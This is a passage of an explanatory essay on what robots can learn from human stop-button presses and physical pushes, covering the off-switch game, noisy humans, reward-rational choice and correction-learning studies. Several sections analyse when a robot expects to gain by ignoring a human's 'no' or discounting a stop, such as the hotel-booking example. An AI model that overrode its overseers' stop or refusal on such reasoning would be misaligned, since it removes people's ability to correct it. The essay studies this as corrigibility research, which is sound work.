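1 / (1 + e^(−*βU*)).

Here *β* is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the symbol for the reciprocal, so theirs rises as the person gets less reliable.) At *β* = 0 she presses half the time whatever the robot is doing, and as *β* grows she approaches the rational human. At *β* = 1 she stops an action worth −5 about 99% of the time, one worth −1 about 73% of the time, one worth +1 about 27% of the time, and one worth +5 less than 1% of the time. Most of her mistakes involve actions that do little good or harm. After a stop, the robot can be fairly confident that the action wasn't very good, but rather less confident that it was bad.

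Noise also reduces what the robot gains by asking. If its belief about *U* is normal with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the benefit of waiting over its best alternative is

*σ*² × (average slope) − |*μ*| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how much more readily the human approves as utility rises. For lightning, the slope is zero because whether it strikes does not depend on *U*. Only the loss on the right then remains. A toddler's slope is probably only slightly above zero.

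*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) replaces the formula with the probability that the human gives the wrong answer. This is enough to describe any kind of irrationality when there are only two answers, and the probability can differ between good and bad actions. Even a small error rate can lead a confident robot to discount a stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot is 95% sure the action is wanted and the human answers wrongly 5% of the time. Correct stops then make up 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% of all cases, and mistaken stops make up 0.95 × 0.05, also 4.75%. After a stop, the robot should therefore think it equally likely that the action was wanted and that it wasn't.

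Overlooking bad actions and interrupting good ones have very different effects on what the robot can learn. If a supervisor overlooks half of the robot's bad actions but never interrupts a good one, each stop is conclusive evidence that the action was bad, but the robot should distrust her silence. If she instead catches every bad action and also interrupts a fair number of good ones, her silence is more informative than her stops.

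Neth uses a second version of the hotel example to show that a small amount of noise can be enough for a robot to ignore a "no". Rob believes that Alice's utility lies between −10 and 90, so booking outright is worth 40. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, because of a bad line, a fib or some self-deception, Rob expects to do better by booking without asking. At 2%, there is still roughly a 16% chance that she would like the hotel after she says "no". The booking would gain her 45 on average if she likes the hotel and lose her only 5 on average if she doesn't, so Rob still expects it to be worth about +2.8 after she has refused it.

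Rob would still value hearing the answer, or at least wouldn't mind. But deferring binds Rob to the answer, which is no longer the same as learning from it when signals are misleading. Neth grants that Rob's reasoning looks acceptable if Rob's prior is reasonable, but it can look really bad if the prior is strange. The off-switch game was appealing because nobody would have to write down the correct reward function, but Neth objects that writing down the correct prior is presumably just as hard. The table above gives a second reason to worry about the prior, since it also determines how far a lesson extends. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, re-prove the main results with a robot that learns utilities from a person's past choices, and they too leave the effects of the prior and of repeated play to future work.

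The paper's model of a fallible human fits easily into the extension. People who are short of time, or who can barely tell two options apart, behave as if they had added random noise to each option's utility before comparing them. In the extended model, the human therefore presses stop when *L* + *O* + *N* is below zero, where *N* is normal noise with mean zero. If all three parts have the same variance, the noise lowers the chance that a stopped action really was unwanted today from 100% to 80%, but lowers the chance that it will be unwanted next time only from 67% to 63%.

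*N* and *O* both take a new value each time, so a robot that sees only the presses can't tell them apart. A careless person with steady wishes (the "unrelated" reading) and a careful person whose wishes vary from day to day (the "not now" reading) can leave identical records of stops and passes. The two readings differ on whether today's halt was a mistake, and the robot can't settle the question by counting presses.

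An agent does learn more about a person's lasting preferences from repeated presses of the stop button, but slowly. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots took longer to learn from a less rational human because each order was weaker evidence of what the person wanted.

### When the human knows something the robot doesn't

So far, *U* has stood for the human's own wishes, which she knows perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers cases where the value of an action depends on facts, and the human and the assistant each know only some of them. In the paper's File Deletion Game, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written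 for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs for running the code are as follows.

| Human's computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 (files deleted) | −5 (computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing deleted) | +5 (files deleted faster) |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running anything. If the human's computer runs version 1.0, her payoff from letting the assistant proceed is +3 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −1, so she switches the assistant off. If it runs version 2.0, the average is +2, so she tells the assistant to go ahead. The assistant therefore learns the version number from whether she presses "off", but not whether she likes having files deleted, because she wants that in every case in the table.

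The press doesn't show that the action was bad. On version 1.0, half of the code the human blocks is legacy code that would have worked and earned +3. In the original game a rational human never stops a good action, but here she does because she can't see the code and has to judge by an average. An assistant holding legacy code could infer from the press that the computer runs version 1.0, where legacy code works, so the press is excellent evidence that its proposal was sound.

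Always asking earns this pair +1 on average, however, while they can earn +1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still presses "off" on version 1.0 and only there, but now every press prevents a crash, so the assistant can conclude that the blocked action was bad. The human's rule for pressing is the same in both arrangements, and only the assistant's rule for asking has changed. A robot that doesn't account for when it asks will therefore misjudge what it can infer from the answers.

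A variant by Garber and colleagues has three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and new payoffs, and the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number. When the pair play as well as they can, she switches the assistant off on both 1.0 and 1.1, and in half of those cases the code would have worked. Once she can see the full version number, the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code under the best plan, and she presses "off" only to prevent a crash. So a stop from a well-informed person can be much stronger evidence about an action than a stop from an equally rational person who is partly guessing. In a kitchen, a stop from someone who has watched the mug all the way from the counter is better evidence than one from someone who has just looked up and seen an arm.

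These games last one round, the human is rational and loses nothing by giving feedback, and both players know the payoffs. Garber and colleagues ask whether situations like their examples come up often. The general pattern seems fairly common, though. People stop a robot because a guest is asleep next door, or because the laptop on the desk belongs to someone else, and the robot usually has no sensor for either.

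A fact of this kind doesn't fit neatly into *L* or *O*. An operating system can stay the same for years, which would make it part of the lasting utility, and then change suddenly with an upgrade. An assistant that stored the stop as "she dislikes deleting files" would refuse to run legacy code that works today, and would keep refusing to run modern code after the upgrade. If it stored "her computer runs version 1.0" instead, it would run the legacy code and know to check the version before running modern code.

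## What the person could have done instead

In the off-switch game, the robot learns something from a press only because the human could have let it carry on. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this reasoning to almost anything people do around a robot, including pushing its arm, telling it to avoid the rug and lining up their shoes by the front door. They treat each act as a choice among options and assume that people tend to pick options that get them more of what they want. What a robot learns from a stop therefore depends on what it thinks the person could have done instead.

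### A signal as a choice

To interpret an act in this way, a robot needs a choice set, which lists the options the person had, and a grounding, which maps each option to a robot trajectory. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and a button press isn't a trajectory. With an off switch, the person can either press it or do nothing. In the grounding that Jeon and colleagues use, doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot had planned. Pressing the switch stands for the same trajectory up to the moment of the press, after which the robot stays where it is until the time for the task runs out.

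The probability that the person picks a particular option is then

e^(*β* × reward of its trajectory) / (sum of e^(*β* × reward) over all the options).

Here *β* is again the rationality coefficient, and with two options this is the formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for a fallible human. When *β* is very large, the person always picks the best option, and a press of the off switch implies a simple inequality:

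reward of stopping and staying put ≥ reward of carrying on.

The two trajectories are identical until the press, so that part cancels and only the rest of the plan matters.

Like Alice's "no" to the hotel, the inequality doesn't show how bad the plan was. Yet in their introduction, Jeon and colleagues describe someone switching a robot off in a panic, and want the robot to learn that its plan had a "tragically low reward". Their formula doesn't support that conclusion. In their model, if a plan is worse than staying put, the person stops it with a probability between one half and one. A single press can therefore at most double the odds that the plan was a catastrophe rather than a nuisance. If the robot believed beforehand that a nuisance was 50 times as likely as a catastrophe, it should still believe after the press that a nuisance is at least 25 times as likely.

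A person's panic when pressing the stop button may be better evidence than the press itself. The choice set contains only "press" and "do nothing", so the robot ignores how the person pressed. Seeing someone lunge across the desk would give it good reason to suspect a disaster, but to infer this it would need a model of when people lunge.

### Three explanations for one press

Suppose the arm is just about to reach the laptop when someone presses stop. In this invented example, the rest of the plan scores 3 for passing over the laptop, 2 for speed and 1 for delivering the coffee. The person gives these features the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, so carrying on is worth 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*. Standing still scores zero on all three features. The stop therefore implies that

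3*a* + 2*b* + *c* ≤ 0.

| Weights (*a*, *b*, *c*) | What the person wants | Value of carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 1) | Coffee, but not over the laptop | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| (0, −1, 1) | Coffee, but more slowly | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| (0, 0, −1) | No coffee | −1 |

All three people would press the button, but they want different things from the robot next time. The first would accept a detour, the second would accept a slower crossing, and the third wants the robot to leave the mug on the counter. If the person was worried about the laptop but the robot learns to slow down, the mug will spend longer above the laptop than before.

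The press rules out half of all possible combinations of weights, because the boundary 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* = 0 is a flat plane that cuts the space of weights in two. One combination it rules out is (0, 0, 1), which describes someone who wants coffee and doesn't care how it arrives. But if a perfectly reliable person stops the same plan at the same point again, the robot only gets the same inequality, so repeating the press doesn't show it which row of the table she belongs to.

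### Standing still, waiting and going round

The inequality also rules out people who might well press the button. Someone with the weights (−1, 0, 4) dislikes having a mug above her laptop but wants her coffee badly. Carrying on is worth −3 + 4 = +1 to her, so in the model she lets the arm cross. In a real kitchen she would probably press the button and expect the robot to find another way round. The model excludes her because, in it, a press stops the robot for good and she never gets her coffee.

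The robot therefore has to infer both the person's weights and what she expected it to do after the halt. Assuming she expected it to stay stopped permanently is reasonable if she wants no coffee at all, but fits "not now" badly, since a person on a video call expects the robot to wait and then continue. If the robot waits for the call to end and takes the same path, it crosses the same laptop at the same speed and delivers the same coffee, so *a*, *b* and *c* all cancel. The robot can then infer from the stop only that disturbing the call is worse than waiting, and nothing about laptops.

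For "not this way", it makes sense to compare the robot's path with a corrected one. If the detour scores 0 for the laptop, 1 for speed and 1 for delivery, then delivery cancels out and the stop implies that 3*a* + *b* ≤ 0. The next table shows what happens if the robot initially gives each of five kinds of person a 20% probability, assumes *β* = 1, and sees one press. The column for waiting relies on the assumption that people's feelings about calls are unrelated to the other weights.

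| Weights | What the person wants | If a press means "stay put for good" | If it means "wait, then carry on" | If it means "take the detour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 1) | Coffee, but not over the laptop | 31% | 20% | 26% |
| (0, −1, 1) | Coffee, but more slowly | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| (0, 0, −1) | No coffee | 25% | 20% | 14% |
| (−1, 0, 4) | Coffee above all, preferably not over the laptop | 9% | 20% | 26% |
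| (0, 0, 1) | Coffee by any route | 9% | 20% | 14% |

The figure for the person in the fourth row falls from 20% to 9% under one grounding and rises to 26% under another, although the press and the weights are the same. A robot that always assumes "stay put for good" will tend to underestimate how much people care about their coffee.

Taken literally, this grounding can make the robot learn the opposite of what the person meant. Suppose the mug is already above the laptop when she presses stop. The arm needs one more second to carry it across, and the task has ten seconds left. If the arm freezes, the mug spends ten seconds above the laptop instead of one. Under this grounding, someone who dislikes having the mug there should have let the arm continue, so the robot would conclude that she likes having mugs above her laptop.

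In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem by ending the trajectory at the stop, so nothing after it counts. They also assume that the person can see the planned path and picks the best stopping point along it. A stop then implies the stretch just before it was worth having, which will mislead the robot if the person reacted a second late.

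Some robots can't simply stay put. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) study two-legged robots that receive an emergency stop while walking, running or dancing. They note that forcing such a robot to stop upright can be worse than a controlled fall. Their system estimates whether the robot can still come to a stand. If it can't, the system damps its joints and lets it fall. In simulations starting from 179,650 poses in recorded human movement, the stopping controller succeeded 96.4% of the time, but the robot became harder to stop upright at around 2 to 3 metres per second.

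If a running robot falls after someone presses stop, it should infer what the person wanted from what she thought would happen. She probably expected it to stand still. If the robot used the actual outcome, it would conclude that she preferred a crash to whatever it had been doing.

There are other baselines besides standing still. For punishment, Jeon and colleagues compare the robot's trajectory with the one the person expected, because experiments show that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. A stop might work the same way if the robot normally goes round the laptop and one day doesn't. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) compare each of the robot's actions with the best one available, and assume that a stop becomes more likely as the shortfalls add up. Under their model, the person who wants coffee above all would stop the arm, since a detour gets her the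 coffee without the risk. But the stop doesn't show what the best action was, so the robot has to work that out separately for every reward function it considers.

### Pressing stop when a push was possible

Someone standing next to the arm can push it instead of stopping it. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback "meta-choice", and treat it as further evidence of what the person wants. They also point out that a robot standing still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to do nothing would have said so. By the same logic, a person who was only worried about the laptop could have pushed the arm around it, so pressing stop suggests that this detour wouldn't have satisfied her.

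In the model, the person first picks a kind of feedback and then a particular act of that kind. The probability of picking each kind is proportional to

e^(*β*₀ × the reward she can expect from using it).

The new coefficient *β*₀ measures how carefully the person chooses between kinds of feedback, and each kind has its own *β* for how well she carries it out. This lets the robot distinguish a bad choice of feedback from poor execution. For example, a person may be right to push a heavy arm but push it to the wrong place.

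In the mug example, suppose the only possible push sends the arm along the detour, which is worth *b* + *c*, and the person makes no mistakes once she has chosen between pushing and stopping. A press is still worth 0. The detour is worth 1 to the person worried about the laptop, so with *β*₀ = 1 she presses stop 27% of the time and pushes otherwise. The person who wants a slower robot presses stop 50% of the time, and the person who wants no coffee 73% of the time. If the three were equally likely at first, a press raises the probability of "no coffee" from 33% to 49% and lowers that of "not over the laptop" to 18%. The robot therefore concludes nearly the opposite of what it did when the person could only stop it.

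Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid where a robot had to reach a goal without crossing lava. A simulated person could switch the robot off or correct its path. In one layout, every available correction went through the lava, so switching the robot off was the best choice. A robot that considered the rejected corrections became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the use of the off switch. In the other layout, a correction was the better choice, and the robot learned from the unused off switch that reaching the goal was important.

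The extra information was useful only if the simulated person chose the kind of feedback carefully. At *β*₀ = 0, where she chose at random, the two robots did equally well, and the advantage grew as *β*₀ rose. In those tests the robot knew the true *β*₀. When Jeon and colleagues gave it a wrong value, it learned badly from a person who chose at random, because it treated her choices as informative. If the person chose even moderately carefully, a wrong value did little harm. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping meta-choice for people who seem to be poor at it.

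People also choose the easier option. Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model could include the person's own effort. Suppose pushing the arm takes her 2 units of effort. After she presses the button, "no coffee" is only 1.3 times as likely as "not over the laptop", compared with 2.7 times when pushing took no effort. Some people dislike touching robots, as Förster and colleagues suspected of their participants, and their choice of a button over a push may mean very little. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the robot a model of how much effort each kind of feedback takes and which kinds the person prefers to give. The robot uses this model to decide what feedback to ask for, but a robot could also use it to interpret feedback it didn't request.

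A robot can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot that is unsure should assume more options rather than fewer. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming fewer. Their example is a person steering an assistive arm who can't avoid spilling most of her coffee. If the robot assumes that she could have kept the cup upright, it may become certain that she wants the coffee spilled. If it assumes too few options, the worst outcome is that it learns nothing.

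Both papers studied demonstrations, and their recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The long list helped, on average, when the best option on it was one the person really had. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, the largest errors came when the robot assumed the person had a better option than any she really had and also overlooked some of her real ones. In the worst cases, it learned the opposite of what she wanted. For a stop, it is dangerous to list a push that the person couldn't have made. Someone who presses a remote control from the sofa can't reach the arm, and a robot that assumes she could have pushed it may wrongly conclude that she doesn't want coffee.

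### How reliable to assume people are

Researchers often set *β* to a fixed number, such as 1, for every person and every kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this matters by having a robot learn from simulated people in a grid of coloured squares, using demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, or stops. When the robot overestimated a person's reliability, it learned rewards that led to clearly worse behaviour. When it underestimated her reliability, its estimates of the rewards were less accurate, but its behaviour hardly suffered.

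An accidental stop shows why the two errors differ. Suppose the person's elbow hits the stop button during a crossing that is worth +1 to her, and the robot thinks the crossing might instead be worth −1. The press multiplies the odds of −1 by e^*β*. If the robot assumes that *β* is 1, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7, and a few uneventful crossings will correct the mistake. If it assumes that *β* is 10, they rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the robot may never try the crossing again.

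If the person really does object but the robot's *β* is too low, the robot still learns the right thing, though slowly. At an assumed *β* of 1, each press multiplies the odds that the person objects by 2.7, so five presses raise them about 148-fold, as much as a single press at an assumed *β* of 5.

Ghosal and colleagues prove more general versions of both points. If the person always picks the best option, the true reward function remains among those that best explain her choices, whatever *β* the robot assumes. If she makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed *β* grows. They therefore advise assuming a low *β* if the robot can't get a good estimate. They estimated *β* by having people give feedback for a goal the robot already knew, which in a kitchen would mean something like a practice session in stopping the robot.

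Their evidence about stops comes from theory and simulation, since their seven human participants gave only demonstrations and comparisons. When simulated people were short-sighted about future rewards, fitting *β* to their stops helped only slightly, and the improvement wasn't significant. A low guess for *β* also has a drawback when the person means "never". The grid contained nothing like a laptop that a single spill could ruin, so a robot that needs five stops to learn the lesson looks better there than it would on a real desk.

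A low *β* is also a crude way to allow for accidents. In the formula, people make most of their mistakes when two options are nearly equal, but an elbow can hit the button however good the plan is. To allow for a 5% chance of an accidental stop when carrying on is worth +10, the robot would need a *β* of about 0.3. It would then expect the person to stop a plan worth −1 only 57% of the time, so it would learn very little from deliberate stops of mildly bad plans. A robot would probably do better with a separate probability for accidents, as in the mug calculation in the first section.

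### Stops compared with other feedback

Stopping a robot gives it limited information, even if the person never makes a mistake. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how many possible reward functions a robot can rule out using stops, corrections, demonstrations and comparisons. It uses the "stay put" grounding and assumes the person never errs. A stop compares a trajectory with a halted version of itself, so the resulting inequality can involve only features found along that trajectory. If the arm never goes near the edge of the table, stopping it on that path any number of times will teach the robot nothing about table edges.

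A comparison can involve any two trajectories. The robot could show its owner a fast crossing and a slow one that are otherwise identical, and her choice would depend only on *b*, the weight on speed. Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out every reward function ruled out by stops, as well as some others. The proof assumes that at least one comparison gives the robot information that no set of stops could, which is close to assuming the conclusion. However, most tasks with several features probably meet this condition.

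Stops also did worst when feedback was limited. In a small grid with two features, they left the widest range of possible rewards at every amount of feedback from 1 to 20 pieces. More comparisons kept narrowing the range, but additional stops soon made little difference. In a larger test with lava, an algorithm that chose the most informative lessons needed an average of 12 different layouts to teach with stops and 7.5 to teach with comparisons.

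But when Larian and colleagues picked the feedback at random in the lava test, the robot learned more from stops than from comparisons. Many of the stops came just before the robot entered the lava, whereas two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched it. Similarly, if a household robot asked its owner to compare random pairs of routes to the desk, it could take weeks to reach a pair that differed in whether the mug passed over the laptop, while she might well press stop the first time the mug went near the laptop.

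## What a push teaches and what it leaves open

A push, unlike a stop, gives the robot a second path to compare with its own. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey treats every kind of correction as a comparison between the option the person chose and the ones she passed over. Most robots make no such comparison, because impedance control, the spring-like response from the first section, just returns the arm to its planned path. If the spring had a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre (an invented figure), the person would have to push with a steady 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, to hold the mug 20 centimetres to one side of that path.

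Losey and colleagues list other ways engineers have made robots respond to contact. Some robots stop, go limp, move in the direction of the force or change the timing of their motion, and one learns how stiff to be. All of them return to the original plan afterwards. That makes sense if the main worry is safety, because the robot has to react to an unexpected bump at once and can respond in any of these ways without knowing why someone touched it. But the robot then applies the "unrelated" reading to every push, even when the same person has moved its arm away from her laptop three times.

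### From a push to a change of weights

Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2017, in the research paper that Robohub later summarised. Their robot assumes that people push it on purpose, because something about its plan is wrong. It responds to a push in four steps:

1. It measures the push as torque (twisting force) at its joints.
2. It bends its planned path to fit. The path behaves like an elastic band pinned at both ends, so the point under the person's hand moves furthest, neighbouring points move less, and the start and goal stay put.
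3. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the bent one.
4. It shifts each weight by the difference and plans a new path.

In the reward convention that Losey and colleagues use, where a higher score is better, the last step is

new weight = old weight + *α* × (feature total on the bent path − feature total on the planned path).

The learning rate *α* sets how far one push can move a weight.

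Take the two routes for the mug from the first section. The direct path lasts 6 seconds, 2 of them above the laptop, and the detour lasts 9. As in the experiments, one weight is fixed in advance, here −1 for each second taken. The weight on seconds above the laptop starts at 0, so the robot has no objection to the crossing. The person pushes the arm, and on the bent path the mug would spend only 0.5 seconds above the laptop. With *α* = 0.4 (all these numbers are invented), the new weight is

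0 + 0.4 × (0.5 − 2) = −0.6.

The direct path now scores −7.2 and the detour −9, so the robot returns to the direct path. A second push of the same size takes the weight to −1.2 and the direct path to −8.4, which is still better than the detour. A third push takes the weight to −1.8 and the direct path to −9.6, and the robot then takes the detour.

A real arm can follow a continuous range of paths, and each correction would usually shift its path a little. In a simulated laptop task, Losey and colleagues' robot needed four corrections before it avoided the laptop unaided. A comparison robot that kept each bend in its path but did not update its weights needed more corrections.

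The rule approximates Bayes' rule. The robot assumes that people are more likely to choose a bent path with a higher reward (the Boltzmann model) and that they dislike effort. Its prior over the weights is a bell curve around their initial values, with variance *α*. A robot that is unsure of its initial weights has a large *α* and learns a lot from each push. To respond quickly enough during the task, it keeps only the most probable set of weights instead of its whole belief. In a simulation with two possible objectives, this shortcut raised the normalised regret (a measure of the reward lost compared with the ideal path) only slightly, to 0.62 from 0.55 for a fuller calculation.

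The bending step has a larger effect on interpretation. Because the start and goal stay fixed, the robot never interprets a push to mean that the person doesn't want the coffee delivered, or wants it in half an hour. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about the timing of a motion would need a different method. In effect, the robot takes every push to mean "not this way". That is probably a better default than "unrelated" when somebody has a hand on the arm, but the designers still chose it before anyone pushed.

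### Testing the rule on people

In the first user study, ten participants worked with a seven-jointed JACO2 arm that carried a cup. Besides the laptop task, they did one in which the arm tilted the cup and another in which it carried the cup too high above the table. Participants tried each task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that only gave way like a spring. The researchers showed them the robot's planned path and the desired one, and told them to correct the robot with as little interaction as possible.

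With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing during the 15-second motion. The arm also stayed closer to the desired behaviour. On seven-point scales, participants rated the learning robot's understanding at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other robot, and its collaboration at 4.8 against 1.8. But they didn't find it more predictable. One remarked that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode". This participant may have noticed a threshold like the one in the mug example, where the weight can change for a while before the robot's route changes much.

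The more useful result is that the rule worked with the clumsy pushes of people who had never used the arm before. Ratings of statements such as "the robot learned from my corrections" are less informative, because a robot that cannot learn was never likely to score well on them. Conditions were favourable, though, since every push was supposed to be a correction, each task had one thing wrong with it, and the robot already had a feature for that thing. The experiment also tested learning within a task, and the original 2017 paper leaves open how and when a lesson, such as going around a laptop, should carry over to new tasks.

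### Why the lesson is not a prohibition

The weight of −1.8 in the mug example is a cost, so a detour that takes more than 3.6 extra seconds will outbid it.

More pushes would raise the limit, but the person has no reason to keep pushing once the arm is going around her laptop. Someone who mildly dislikes mugs above her laptop and someone who would never allow one there both stop at that point, so the robot learns the same weight from both. That weight is only slightly larger than the one needed to make the arm go around in today's room. To teach the robot a strict rule, the second person would have to keep pushing an arm that was already doing what she wanted.

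Later pushes can also undo what the robot learned. After several pushes, each weight equals its initial value plus *α* times the sum of all the changes in that feature, and the robot keeps no other record of the pushes. Suppose a week later a vase stands on the detour. The person pushes the arm back towards the laptop to save the vase, so the planned path spends 1.5 more seconds above the laptop. The weight rises from −1.8 to −1.2, the value it had after two pushes, and the robot chooses the direct path again. If it has no feature for vases, it will carry the mug over the laptop the next morning even if the vase has gone.

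For many preferences this flexibility is useful. If an elbow knocks the arm, one push the other way can correct what the robot learned, and someone who changes her mind about how high the arm should carry a cup can simply show it. A robot that turned every push into a constraint would be stuck with its mistakes. But if the person did mean "never", she can't tell that the robot has learned something weaker, because she sees the arm go around her laptop as she wanted.

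### One push, several changes

The mug example has one weight to learn, but a real push may tilt a mug as well as lower it. Suppose a push reduces the mug's height by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and increases its tilt by 0.1. With *α* = 1, the basic rule lowers the weight on height by 0.3 and raises the weight on tilt by 0.1.

Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that the person is trying to change only one feature at a time. The robot puts all features on a common scale, picks the one that changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, it would learn about height and ignore the tilt. The person can still correct the tilt a moment later with another push.

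The restriction made no difference when a simulated person pushed perfectly. The researchers then simulated someone who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards her own body as well. She had to correct the ordinary robot during an average of 5.24 time steps and the one-feature-at-a-time robot during 3.56. The difference arose because her early pushes taught the ordinary robot to stay near her, which she then had to counteract.

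The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants corrected an arm that carried a cup too high, and in some cases also at the wrong angle. They knew which features the robot could learn about and which of the two rules it was using. When both features were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot finished with clearly better weights. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the tilt alone but worse at learning the height. It may have done worse on height because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, in which case the robot would have discarded all the information about height in those pushes.

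In both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants agreed that they had less to undo. But they spent about as much time and force on it as on the ordinary robot. The rule assumes that the person intends a single change, so it is slightly odd that it helped most when two things needed changing. Losey and colleagues suggest that the restriction becomes more useful as the teaching gets harder, but leave open whether it is the better choice for simple tasks.

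Choosing the largest change is also only a guess about what the person wanted. If the laptop is near the edge of the table, dragging the arm away from the laptop may change the arm's distance from the edge more than its distance from the laptop. A robot using the basic rule would learn something about both, but the one-at-a-time robot would learn only about the edge. The person would then have to push it again without knowing why the first push had failed.

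### Several pushes, one message

Some corrections take more than one push because the person can't fix everything at once. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) describe two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of the table. Someone wants the bag put down on the other side, without squashing or stretching it, but can attend to only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm the right way changes the bag's shape, and then pushing the second arm the same way restores it.

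A robot that interprets each push separately will take the first one as evidence that the shape of the bag doesn't matter. It could wait until the end and compare the final path with the original one, but then it would learn too late to help with the current task. The final path may also be misleading, since the bag is still out of shape along parts of it.

Li and colleagues instead have the robot score the whole series of pushes under each reward function it is considering. The robot adds up the reward of the path after each push, weighting earlier pushes differently from later ones, and subtracts the person's effort. It then works out the best score possible under that reward function with the same number of pushes. The smaller the person's shortfall from that best score, the more probable the reward function, in proportion to e^(−shortfall).

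Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot is comparing two people, one who cares about the destination and the shape of the bag and one who cares only about the destination. The pushes score 7 out of a possible 8 under the first person's reward function and 9 out of a possible 12 under the second's. The shortfalls are 1 and 3, so the first person is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to have made those pushes. Even someone who cares about the bag's shape has to squeeze or stretch it a little, so the first push adds little to her shortfall. Someone who didn't care about the shape would have had no reason to make the effort to restore it.

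Nine people tried this with two real robot arms, five times each. The robot had to pick the right reward function out of three, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

| What the robot considered | Correct reward function identified |
|---|---|
| The pushes as a series | 82% |
| Only the original and final paths | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

Treating the pushes separately was therefore no better than guessing. Sometimes the robot favoured the right objective at first but moved away from it after more pushes, because it counted each one as further evidence for the wrong objective. The accuracy of the series method varied considerably between participants, and the robot had only three candidate objectives to choose from, which is very few for a household robot.

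A second experiment, in which fifteen people corrected simulated robots in a web browser, suggests when the extra calculation is worthwhile. With a single robot, comparing the original and final paths worked about as well as considering the whole series of corrections, because people could get the final path nearly right. With two robots that had to keep formation, that comparison did much worse. One arm with one mug may be closer to the easy case, unless the person has to drag the arm off the laptop first and straighten the mug afterwards.

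The method also requires deciding which pushes to interpret together. Li and colleagues group all the pushes made during one attempt at the task and assume that they reflect the same preferences. That is reasonable for two pushes a few seconds apart. But a push on Monday and another on Tuesday may have different reasons, and a robot that looked for a single objective behind both could infer a preference the person never had.

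### Pushes about something the robot cannot represent

All of these methods choose among features the robot already has. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) explains that, in the laptop case, a robot with no working feature for distance to objects will attribute the push to some other feature. It may conclude that the person wants the mug lower, or further from the wall, and change its behaviour accordingly.

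Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot still divides its belief among hypotheses that are all wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) also estimates how well any known feature explains the push, reusing the rationality coefficient *β*. If a push looks irrational under every objective the robot can represent, the person may well be pursuing one it can't represent.

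For speed, the robot estimates *β* from wasted effort. It calculates the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares that with the push it felt:

estimated *β* = *k* / (2*λ* × (strength of actual push² − strength of gentlest push²)).

Here *k* is the number of independent directions in which the person can push, and *λ* is how much people are assumed to mind effort. Suppose the robot's only feature is the height of the mug. Someone who wants the mug lower pushes with 3 units of force downwards and, by accident, 1 unit sideways. The squared strength of this push is 10, the gentlest equivalent push has a squared strength of 9, and the difference is 1. Someone else wants the mug away from the laptop and pushes with 4 units sideways and 1 unit down. The squared strength of this push is 17, the gentlest equivalent has a squared strength of 1, and the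 difference is 16. The robot can interpret the second push only as an inefficient way to lower the mug slightly, so its estimate of *β* is one-sixteenth as large.

The robot next converts *β* into a probability *p* that its known features explain the push. This requires recordings of pushes for which the researchers knew what the person was trying to correct. Written for rewards (Bobu and colleagues use costs, so their version has a minus sign), the update becomes

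new weight = old weight + *α* × *p* × (change in the feature).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary rule. When *p* is 0.1, a push that would have moved a weight by 0.6 moves it by 0.06.

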